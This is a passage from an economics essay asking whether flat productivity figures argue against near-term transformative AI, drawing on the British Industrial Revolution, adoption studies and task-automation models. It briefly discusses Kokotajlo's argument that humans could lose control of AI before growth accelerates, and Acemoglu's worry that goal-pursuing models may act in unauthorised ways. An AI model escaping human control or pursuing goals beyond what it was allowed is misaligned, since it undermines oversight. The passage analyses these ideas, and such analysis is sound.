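Measured output per hour first falls by 10 per cent, although the firm is producing as much as ever. In the third year it jumps by nearly 17 per cent, although the true rise is 5 per cent. On a graph, measured output per hour dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

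Measured total factor productivity (TFP) is also too high. By the third year the firm has $2 million of capital that does not appear in the accounts. If capital normally earns 15 per cent a year, $0.3 million of the extra sales is a return on that capital. Only the other $0.2 million, or 2 per cent, is a gain in efficiency, but measured TFP rises by the full 5 per cent.

How much AI progress this effect could be hiding depends on how much unrecorded staff time firms put into AI. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a survey in which US executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, which is about 1 per cent of what an average American worker produces. If firms also put five times that amount into unrecorded staff time, having put in nothing in 2022, measured output would now be about 5 per cent too low, and four years of growth would look about 1.3 points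 a year too slow. If the unrecorded time were worth only as much as the recorded spending, the error would be about a quarter of a point a year.

On generous assumptions, the J-curve could hide all of the 1.0 to 1.2 points a year that Anthropic's researchers expect, but it could not hide growth anywhere near 20 per cent a year. Those assumptions are also doubtful, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and a firm that has not begun to reorganise has no hidden investment. Low adoption is a simpler explanation for the missing gains at those firms.

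### Forecasts that rely on slow adoption

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher until 1993, thinks the present boom will end as earlier ones did. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), he predicts that AI will take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth or the share of people in work. Steam, electricity and personal computers all required firms to reorganise and build up other kinds of capital first. Hanson expects transformative AI eventually, but thinks a falling population may halt innovation before then.

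Hanson quotes an opposing view from Andrew McAfee, who studies how technology changes business and expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that getting economic value out of AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried found it hard. The history of electricity supports Hanson. The internet shortens delivery time, but most of the decades-long delay before factories benefited from electricity came after the power lines had arrived.

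Hanson's claim that one can see the big picture without following the technical details is harder to accept. In every earlier case people had to do the reorganising, since no motor could redesign a factory. Whether AI can help redesign a firm is a technical question, and the answer affects how long adoption will take. One of Hanson's readers raised this possibility in a comment but thought it was a long way off. Disputes like this one support the claim in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree more about the history of technology than about AI.

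The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor follow the technical details and also expect slow change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and it is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to test new systems slowly, even excellent ones.

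On this view, slow diffusion limits AI's effects however capable AI becomes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception only for a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, Narayanan says, nothing a company achieves in the lab will put everyone out of work overnight.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, go furthest in separating capability from growth. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent, about double the usual US rate, is more reasonable.

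### Acemoglu on capability and adoption

In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers?*, Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely within ten years. One reason he gives is weak capability, as AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs. Another is slow adoption, as organisations have to make many changes before they can use AI well.

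Acemoglu's example is speech recognition. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy, but consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and software that did not work together. The program's accuracy may explain as much, because at 95 per cent a 300-word letter contains about fifteen wrong words, and finding and correcting them could take as long as typing the letter. Slow adoption may have been a sensible response to a product that was not good enough.

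In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have impressive capabilities and that AI is potentially transformative (posts collected in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He had seen much less progress in adoption. According to Fortune (2026), he said in August that there was little evidence of wide use beyond coding and that the models needed "a lot of detailed babysitting".

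Acemoglu does not seem to think that slow adoption would protect people from a much better system. The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects* reports his warning that if AI companies achieved artificial general intelligence, it would be "goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs". His forecast of slow change therefore depends heavily on the technology staying well short of human ability, much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's does.

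### The skilled-immigrant argument

Steven Byrnes compares human-level AI to skilled, enterprising immigrants, a comparison Patel borrowed in 2025. If such immigrants can start work in a new economy at once, human-level AI should be able to as well, which is an objection to all these forecasts.

Electric motors were slow to raise productivity because factories had been built for steam. But firms are already organised around people. They have job descriptions, managers, training and email accounts, and an AI that could do everything a capable new employee does could use all of these without anyone redesigning the firm. By this argument, an AI system that does need the firm to be redesigned is not yet equivalent to a skilled person, and a long delay is evidence that it lacks some ability.

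Employers could hire human-level AI workers through the existing system fast enough to affect national statistics. American employers hire about five million people a month, or 60 million a year. If AI filled one in ten of those jobs and the people who would have taken them found equally valuable work elsewhere, the economy would gain six million workers in a year, nearly 4 per cent of its workforce. With labour's share of income at about 60 per cent, output per human hour would rise by a little over 2 per cent a year, which would stand out from ordinary variation within two years. The main difficulty might be computing power. Patel guesses that a gigawatt can run a million AI white-collar workers. At that rate, six million would need six gigawatts, more than three times what Anthropic had at the start of 2026.

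Immigrants do not always join an economy at once, though, most clearly when their occupation requires a licence. A skilled surgeon with decades of practice abroad normally still has to pass American exams and spend years in a hospital training programme to work in the United States. An AI surgeon or lawyer would face at least as long a wait, and legislators might never license it. But only about a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, so these rules can't explain small gains in the rest of the economy.

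Liability applies more widely. An employer is already liable for most mistakes its staff make at work, and it could insure against an AI's mistakes in the same way if it knew how often they happened. However, all copies of a model have the same faults, so a flaw in a popular AI bookkeeper might harm 50,000 firms in the same week, whereas a careless human bookkeeper harms one. Insurers are wary of losses that happen at the same time. Inference Magazine expects people to remain liable for AI systems and so to manage teams of them. The number of systems one person can responsibly supervise would then limit how much work AI does.

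Copying can make AI systems easier to trust, since a good record earned by one copy counts in favour of all the others. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a bank that takes a year to approve a system may approve one that is no longer on sale. Greater ability can also make people more cautious. Acemoglu worries that models trained to pursue goals will do so in unauthorised ways, and according to Gans he would confine them to safe uses. Gans objects that such restrictions would hold back experiments and discovery. If governments imposed them anyway, a very capable system could have little effect on the economy because its capability had led governments to restrict it.

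Company data would be a smaller obstacle for human-level AI than it is for today's models. The economist Christopher Pissarides names limited data as one cause of slow adoption, along with poor infrastructure and uncertainty about technology and regulation. Today, a firm may have to clean up its records before a model can use them. A new employee copes with messy records by asking colleagues which spreadsheet to use, and an AI with the same abilities would do that too. But it would still need permission to use the data, because a client's contract or a privacy law can prevent an outside company from processing certain files, however intelligent its model is.

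The comparison with immigrants fails for physical work, because AI has no body. Even an AI that understood plumbing perfectly would need somebody to make millions of robots before it could do plumbers' work. The argument therefore covers only work that people can do from home, which accounts for 46 per cent of American wages on Erdil's figures. That is still far more work than the six million jobs in the example above.

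Byrnes's argument therefore holds for unlicensed work that people can do on a computer. For such work, the missing gains suggest that recent models fall short of human workers, but they don't show how soon better models will arrive. A system that can do four-fifths of a job can't simply take the job over, as an immigrant could. Someone has to divide up the job, find a person to do the remaining fifth and check the system's work. Adoption might therefore be slow until the system can do the whole job.

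### Which delays would shrink

Programmers adopted AI sooner than most other workers, which fits both explanations. The models are very good at programming, and programming has few barriers to adoption. Programmers don't need a licence, their material is already on a computer, and they can test the result and undo mistakes.

Customer service is a more revealing case because much of it takes place by text or telephone and most of it needs no licence, so a human-level AI could take it over quickly. Yet Acemoglu told Fortune that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years. Unless demand for help has grown a lot, this suggests that the models still can't handle enough of the work to reduce employment.

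The growth in Anthropic's revenue also suggests that the models' ability has been an important limit. Its sales rose about twelvefold in a year when the models improved greatly but laws, office buildings and management habits can have changed only a little. Many customers could evidently use more AI without first spending ten years reorganising.

Better AI should therefore shorten the delays caused by AI's current weaknesses, because firms would spend less time checking its work, preparing data for it and training staff to work around its faults. It could also do part of the reorganising by mapping how a firm handles its orders, writing the new procedures and moving records out of an old database. New firms could build themselves around AI without waiting for old ones to change, just as new factories could be built for unit drive from the start. An AI as enterprising as Byrnes's immigrants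 might found such firms itself, though the AI running the Stockholm café doesn't seem that capable.

Other delays would remain. Legislators would still have to change licensing and liability laws, manufacturers would still have to build robots, and voters might oppose both. Poor countries would still need basic infrastructure. Orrell cites a World Bank report that found 23.4 per cent of formal Indian firms use AI, compared with 42.7 per cent of American firms. According to the report, faster adoption will depend partly on skills, reliable electricity and broadband.

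Premise 3 is therefore false for AI that requires people to reorganise their work, as most AI in use today does. Such AI could be very useful and still take many years to raise productivity. The premise is much more plausible for AI that can take over whole jobs. Regulators might keep an AI doctor out of hospitals for a decade, but few rules would stop a firm from giving its market research or customer emails to an AI that did the work as well as its staff for less money.

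## Slow growth during the British Industrial Revolution

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, so Britain between 1760 and 1870 is a natural test of the sceptics' inference. On current estimates, British productivity stayed almost unchanged for the first sixty or seventy years of that period.

Nobody compiled national productivity figures at the time, so historians have had to reconstruct them. The older figures rest on a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, and show growth surging after 1800. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised them sharply downwards. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) gives output growth of 1.7 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and total factor productivity (TFP) growth of only 0.3 per cent. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial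 Revolution* (Crafts 2019) compares the older estimates with a set based on newer data.

| Growth, per cent a year | Output | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older estimates** | | | |
| 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| **Newer estimates** | | | |
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
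| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

(The older labour productivity figures are per worker and the newer ones per hour.)

The two sets of estimates differ most for 1801 to 1830, where the estimate of labour productivity growth drops from 1.3 per cent a year to 0.29. Deane and Cole divided money incomes by a price index to get real output, and Crafts says they used an unsuitable index. An index that exaggerates a fall in prices also exaggerates output growth.

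The newer figures are still uncertain, especially for hours worked. One alternative estimate of hours implies that labour productivity fell between 1760 and 1800. But *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also found a modest acceleration, using a different method based on wages and population. It estimates that English productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

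The fastest growth in the table, a rise in output per hour of 2.06 per cent a year between 1856 and 1873, was about the same as the US average since 1947. It was revolutionary compared with the early eighteenth century, when the rate was 0.25 per cent. Some economists' test for transformative AI is a tripling of TFP growth. Britain only just met that test between 1830 and 1856, more than sixty years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769.

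### Why booming industries barely moved the national figure

A country's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. An industry that produces 5 per cent of output and grows by 10 per cent a year therefore adds only half a percentage point to national growth.

The contribution rises if the industry keeps outgrowing the rest of the economy. Suppose everything else grows by 1 per cent a year and relative prices stay the same. The industry's share of output reaches 11 per cent after ten years and 41 per cent after thirty, when it adds about 4 percentage points a year to overall growth. But an industry that becomes much more productive usually has to cut its prices. If its prices fall as fast as its relative output rises, its share stays at 5 per cent and it never adds more than half a point.

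British cotton goods became much cheaper, and many of the buyers were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, Britain's export prices fell by about 44 per cent relative to its import prices, so foreigners received part of the benefit.

The new industries were also small. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 per cent of workers in 1851. Farming and most services had changed little. Crafts's 2002 paper attributes about 60 per cent of Britain's TFP growth between 1780 and 1860 to six industries: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways.

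### What steam contributed

Steam power contributed even less to growth. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated its contribution to growth in output per worker, counting both investment in engines and railways and the falling cost of the power and transport they provided.

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
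| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

The first two rows imply that seventy years of steam raised output per worker by about 1 per cent in total. Crafts's 2020 paper gives the same figures before 1830 and somewhat higher ones for the last two periods, 0.41 and 0.31. None of these estimates includes improvements that steam prompted in other industries. Crafts thinks such improvements were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power.

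Early steam engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had taken its predecessor 30 pounds, but the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only 5. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Water remained cheaper for many users, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when each provided about 160,000 horsepower.

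Steam's contribution before 1830 was therefore tiny because engines were not yet worth buying for most factory owners, not because the owners were too slow to adopt a powerful technology. A sceptic in 1800 who inferred from the lack of gains that steam engines were not very useful would have been right about the engines available then.

### Wages that lagged behind output

Wages would have shown even less sign of a transformation. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of national income. Owners invested much of their profit, and after about 1840 wages began to keep up with output.

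Crafts disputes the size of the gap between output growth and wage growth. Using newer output data and Allen's own wage series, he finds that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27 per cent. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute low wage growth to rapid population growth rather than to a shift of income towards the owners of capital.

On either account, wages were a poor guide to how the economy was changing. In Crafts's figures they rose by only 2 per cent between 1790 and 1820. But the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, over twice as fast as the earlier economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have reduced real wages by about 25 per cent. Much of the benefit of industrialisation was therefore that it prevented a fall in living standards, which a wage series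 cannot show directly.

A similar argument that AI is already raising productivity while something else lowers it would need to identify that other factor and give evidence of the size of its effect. For Britain, Crafts can cite a measured population boom and estimates of how population growth usually affects wages.

### An economist in 1830

Even with today's estimates, an economist in 1830, the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, would have found no detectable rise in productivity growth. Total output was growing by 1.62 per cent a year, compared with 0.67 per cent before 1760, but nearly all of the increase came from more total hours worked, mostly because there were more people. Growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.04 percentage points. In modern US data, a rise several times larger would not stand out from ordinary variation.

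Data on particular trades would have been more informative than the national wage figures, which show hardly any of what happened to hand-loom weavers. When machines made yarn cheap, demand for these weavers rose sharply, and their weekly pay went from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

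Britain's slow growth during the Industrial Revolution is the best historical support for the view that productivity statistics are weak evidence about AI. It shows that national productivity can stay almost flat through the early decades of an economic transformation.

### European conquest before growth

In the essay on GDP and AI timelines, Kokotajlo uses the history of European expansion to argue that people might lose control of AI before it noticeably raises world output. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo argues that by then it was already very hard for anyone else to prevent European domination. Yet on the long-run chart Kokotajlo uses, world output in 1700 still seems to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth does not really pick up until about 1850.

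One reader objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. The world's population grew by 0.18 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, twice the rate of the previous five centuries, and Britain's growth rate nearly tripled, from 0.14 to 0.39 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that world output had grown about as fast in some earlier periods, so an observer might have dismissed the change until about 1700. But he accepted that the leading countries' output is a better measure than the world's, and that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for the idea that control could be lost well before growth accelerates.

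The estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues strengthen the objection for England, where productivity began to grow around 1600 after more than three centuries without growth. Spain fits Kokotajlo's claim better. It conquered Mexico and Peru before 1600, and its population grew hardly any faster in the next two centuries than in the Middle Ages.

However, Spain conquered Mexico with ships, steel, local allies and the effects of European diseases, while the later economic growth came from different technologies, such as textile machinery and steam. The case shows that power can shift without economic growth, but not that one technology will shift power first and raise output afterwards. Europeans also conquered most of India and Africa after 1750, when British industrialisation was beginning or well under way. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies, since other cases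 might fit equally well.

### Forecasting from flat figures

The British case is much less helpful to anyone who expects transformation soon. On Crafts's figures, a forecast at the start of each decade from 1770 that output per worker would grow by less than 1 per cent a year over the next ten years would have been right six times in a row. It would first have been wrong in the 1830s, when growth reached about 1.4 per cent. Slow productivity growth did not rule out an eventual transformation, but it was a good guide to the next ten years, which is the period that matters for short timelines.

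This history supports a short timeline only if AI goes through the same stages much faster. Paul Christiano once described a relatively gradual AI transition as like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. About sixty years passed between Watt's patent and the rise in productivity growth after 1830. At ten times the speed, the same interval would last six years, and growth would pick up in late 2028 if we count from ChatGPT's release. At a hundred times the speed, growth would have picked up in the middle of 2023, which did not happen. The history gives no reason to choose one speed over another.

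There are good reasons to expect AI to raise productivity faster than steam did. The cost of steam power in a Lancashire mill fell by four-fifths between 1830 and 1910. One estimate is that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, and at that rate the cost of running them would fall by four-fifths in about eighteen months. A steam engine also had to be built, delivered and supplied with coal, whereas a company can copy a model in minutes if it has the computers to run it. Crafts notes that the wait for large productivity gains has shortened, from about eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and less for computers.

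The biggest difference between AI and steam is that AI may be able to help invent its successors. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to design every better engine, and until about 1850 they had no theory of heat to explain why high pressure saved fuel. Inference Magazine starts from the same slow history of steam and still forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It argues that automated researchers probably wouldn't speed things up much further at first, because AI companies have enough people to think of experiments but too few computers to run them.

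Flat productivity therefore doesn't prove that no transformation has begun, but it isn't a normal sign that one is about to arrive either, because in Britain it was usually followed by another decade of slow growth. Steam took most of a century to go from weak to powerful. Whether AI can do so in a few years depends on how far it can speed up its own improvement, and the history of steam provides no evidence about that.

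## Assisting a worker and replacing one

Premise 2 assumes that AI, like the steam engine, will become useful to more businesses as it improves, so that AI close to transformative would already be very useful. A single job is a good test of this assumption. AI assists a worker when it does some of the tasks and the worker remains responsible for the job, and it replaces the worker when it does the whole job, so that output no longer depends on the worker's hours. An AI system could be close to replacing a worker and still not be much help.

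### How output rises within one job

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work in a job, measured by the time it used to take, and needs none of the worker's time to do it. Work that used to take an hour now takes the worker 1 − s hours, so output per hour is 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

| Share of the job AI does | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
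| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No longer depends on human hours |

Automating the first 10 per cent of the work raises output by 11 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it. The work people still do is a bottleneck that limits the output of everything that depends on it. At 100 per cent, computing power sets the limit instead. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that each extra AI worker would need computing hardware that draws about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a small electric heater.

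In the Windows on Theory blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers how fast a job might move through these stages. If the share of tasks that AI can't do halved every six months, AI would go from doing half of a job to doing 97 per cent of it in two years, and output per hour would rise from twice its old level to 32 times. He calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because it ignores the time firms take to adopt AI and because automation has historically advanced slowly and steadily. If AI instead took over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, a slower rate he also considers, the same change would take 29 years.

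### The time spent checking

In most jobs, using AI takes some of the worker's time, because someone has to tell it what to do and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected time as t/q, where t is the number of minutes it takes to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. This assumes the worker keeps trying until one does.

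Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, or 12 minutes each time a worker delegates it to an AI and checks the result. If the AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a worker who retries until it succeeds spends an average of 12/0.3 = 40 minutes and saves no time. With a less reliable AI, the worker would finish sooner by hand. This may partly explain why AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial.

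Now suppose 90 per cent of a job consists of such tasks.

| AI's success rate | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 times |
| 60% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times |
| 100%, but the worker still checks | 2.7 times |
| 100%, and nobody instructs or checks | 10 times |

Even a perfect model gives less than a threefold gain while a person supervises every task. The rest of the gain comes only when the firm trusts the model enough to stop supervising it, which might happen well after the model has become good enough. The rule also assumes that checking catches every mistake. If it doesn't, the firm also has to pay for the mistakes that get through.

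### When every step has to go right

A job usually has many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If an AI system gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In both cases, the success rate is much lower for longer jobs.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
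|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a model improved from 95 to 99 per cent on each step, a test that scored steps separately would show only a small gain, but a firm that needed all 50 steps done would see the model go from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. Real systems can succeed more often than the table shows if they detect and correct their own mistakes.

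Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

For example, a consultant spends four hours a day on analysis and four on writing. If the quality of each part equals the hours spent on it, and the report's value is the two qualities multiplied together, the report is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If AI does the writing, the consultant can spend all eight hours on analysis, and the report is worth just as much even if the AI writes only half as well (8 × 2 = 16). For the AI to take over the analysis without making the report worse, its analysis would have to reach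 a quality of 8, twice what the consultant achieved without help. Assistance has raised the standard that a replacement must meet, though a firm might accept a worse report to save the consultant's salary.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also find that firms may adopt automation in jumps, sometimes for several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

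### Chains of steps

Demirer and colleagues show how such jumps can happen. In their model, a firm can give AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a person check only the end result. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it avoids the checks between steps.

In one of their examples, a job has three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. If the firm decides on each step separately, it should use AI only for the last one, and the job takes 35.4 units. If AI does all three and a person spends 4 units checking the end result, an attempt succeeds only about a quarter of the time, but the job takes an average of 15.6 units because each failed attempt uses only 4 units of the person's time. The firm should therefore give AI all three steps, including the middle one, which a person does better.

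The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has four steps, and AI is fairly good at two and bad at the other two. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, the firm does best to give both to AI, and the job takes 13 per cent less time. The number of steps AI can do is therefore not enough to predict how much it will help.

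A two-step example shows what happens as AI improves. One step is easy for AI and the other is very hard, and the whole job takes 14 units of time by hand. AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step but is much lower on the hard one. The times below follow from Demirer and colleagues' formulas.

| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Time | Output compared with no AI |
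|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | Person does both steps | 14.0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 | 1.2 times |
| 0.92 | AI does the easy step | 10.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps | 7.4 | 1.9 times |
| 0.99 | AI does both steps | 4.5 | 3.1 times |
| 1.00 | AI does both steps | 4.0 | 3.5 times |

The first half of the improvement in AI quality does not raise output, the next 42 points raise it by about a third, and the last 8 points more than double it. Demirer and colleagues call the returns to better AI non-monotone, meaning that the benefit of each improvement shrinks for a while and then jumps when the firm rearranges the work. Output itself never falls. They compare the pattern to the productivity J-curve, but their model has no initial dip and does not require unrecorded investment.

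They also looked for chains in real work, using data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and people are more likely to give it a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. This supports the idea of chains, but it doesn't test whether productivity jumps as models improve.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the distinction between assistance and replacement to an entire economy. In its "Tool World" scenario, AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems work on their own at least as well as people do, and firms can add more of them by buying computers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions about AI each time.

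| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. A few simulations with runaway growth pull that average up, and the median gap is 2.6 points.

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. In Tool World, the size of the human population limits growth by definition. AI tools make researchers more productive but don't directly help anyone else, so an accountant who used AI to handle twice as many clients would add nothing to output. The 2.0 per cent is therefore probably too low an estimate of what assistance could do. Agent World, by contrast, assumes that AI is safe, that it can take any person's place and that displaced workers cause no disruption.

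The simulations are more useful for showing what matters after replacement. The most important unknown was how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could run, which makes sense once human hours no longer limit output. In most simulations, Agent World moves ahead only after 10 to 15 years, and Sytsma thinks a gradual shift towards it is more likely than a sudden jump.

### The value of tasks AI cannot yet do

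If the last tasks in a job are worth the most, today's uses of AI are a poor guide to its eventual value. Erdil (2025) makes a similar argument about the economy in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do.

Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He reconstructs it roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be worth paying for in 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent. AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15 per cent, making them 17.6 per cent more productive. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 17.6 per cent gives a gain of 0.8 per cent.

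Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for a technology he describes as "LLMs, but better", but he objects that it keeps the list of tasks almost fixed for a decade. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were among the most important things AI could do.

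This is a strong objection to premise 2, but it is little help in estimating dates. Erdil suggests estimating them from the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can do everything people do. He assumes that finding an equally good algorithm would take somewhere between the computing AI developers have used so far and 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous upper limit on what evolution could have used. If each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives about a 20 per cent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly above 10 per cent because AI developers have options that evolution lacked. The range covers at least fifteen powers of ten, so the result depends heavily on how he spreads the probability across it. Erdil rejects the inference from AI's weak present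 uses, but he does not expect transformative AI soon.

### Why some gains should come early

Sceptics can use the 1/(1 − s) formula too. If AI did half of a job without taking any of the worker's time, output per hour would double, and the gain would be noticeable before AI could do every task.

National productivity data limit how much time AI could have saved. On Erdil's figures, pay for jobs that people can do from home is about 28 per cent of US GDP. If AI had saved a fifth of the time in all those jobs, output per hour in them would have risen by 25 per cent and national output by about 7 per cent, assuming demand kept up. That is slightly above the upper limit of about 6 per cent implied by the productivity data for 2023 to 2025. A saving of a tenth would have added about 3 per cent, which is within that limit.

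But this is the time saved after checking, and a model that saves little time may still be close to being very useful. In the checking example, a model that succeeds 34 per cent of the time saves 10 per cent of the worker's time, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time saves 60 per cent. Premise 2 fails only if models can improve that much quickly. If it takes them ten years, firms will have many years of growing gains first, as the sceptics expect.

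### Partial automation as the cheapest outcome

AI may never replace workers in some jobs, because the last improvement needed to replace them would cost more than it saves. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run. Making a model fairly accurate can be cheap, but each further gain in accuracy needs disproportionately more data and computing.

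Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task. An AI system that handles 90 per cent of it costs $10,000, and one that handles 99 per cent costs $200,000. The first saves $90,000 in wages. Upgrading to the second would save another $9,000 but cost another $190,000, so the firm keeps a person for the remaining tenth.

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products or reading scans. They found that a firm developing its own system could profitably automate work that accounts for only about 11 per cent of the wages paid for such tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation.

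That result is less relevant to systems that thousands of firms share. If a supplier could sell the better system in the example to 1,000 firms, the upgrade would save them $9 million in wages, and the supplier would need to spend the extra $190,000 only once. Li and colleagues likewise find that when a whole industry or economy shares a system, much more automation becomes worthwhile, and the systems firms adopt do most of the task. Language models are shared in this way, although adapting one to a particular firm still costs money.

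Barak notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling tenfold or more each year. If the cost of the upgrade fell that fast, it would be $1,900 after two years and worthwhile even for a single firm. Li and colleagues count only the wages saved, but a firm that no longer needs any human hours can also expand without hiring, which might justify paying more for the last improvement.

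So partial automation could last for decades where mistakes are expensive or each workplace needs its own system, but it is less likely to last in work that is much the same everywhere.

### Many jumps at different times

Even if AI changed each job suddenly, the economy might change gradually. Suppose there are 100 jobs of equal size, and each gains nothing from AI until AI can do the whole job. If AI takes over five jobs a year for 20 years, national productivity figures rise smoothly. But if it takes over all 100 within the same two years, the figures barely rise beforehand.

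A few companies' AI models serve nearly every industry, so one improvement could push many jobs past the point where AI can replace the worker. But that point differs between jobs. A translator's work is already text on a screen, while an estate agent has to show people around houses. Under most models of gradual change, AI would therefore replace people in a few jobs well before it transforms the economy, so those jobs are a better place to look for early signs than the national average.

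### Jobs that AI can already do alone

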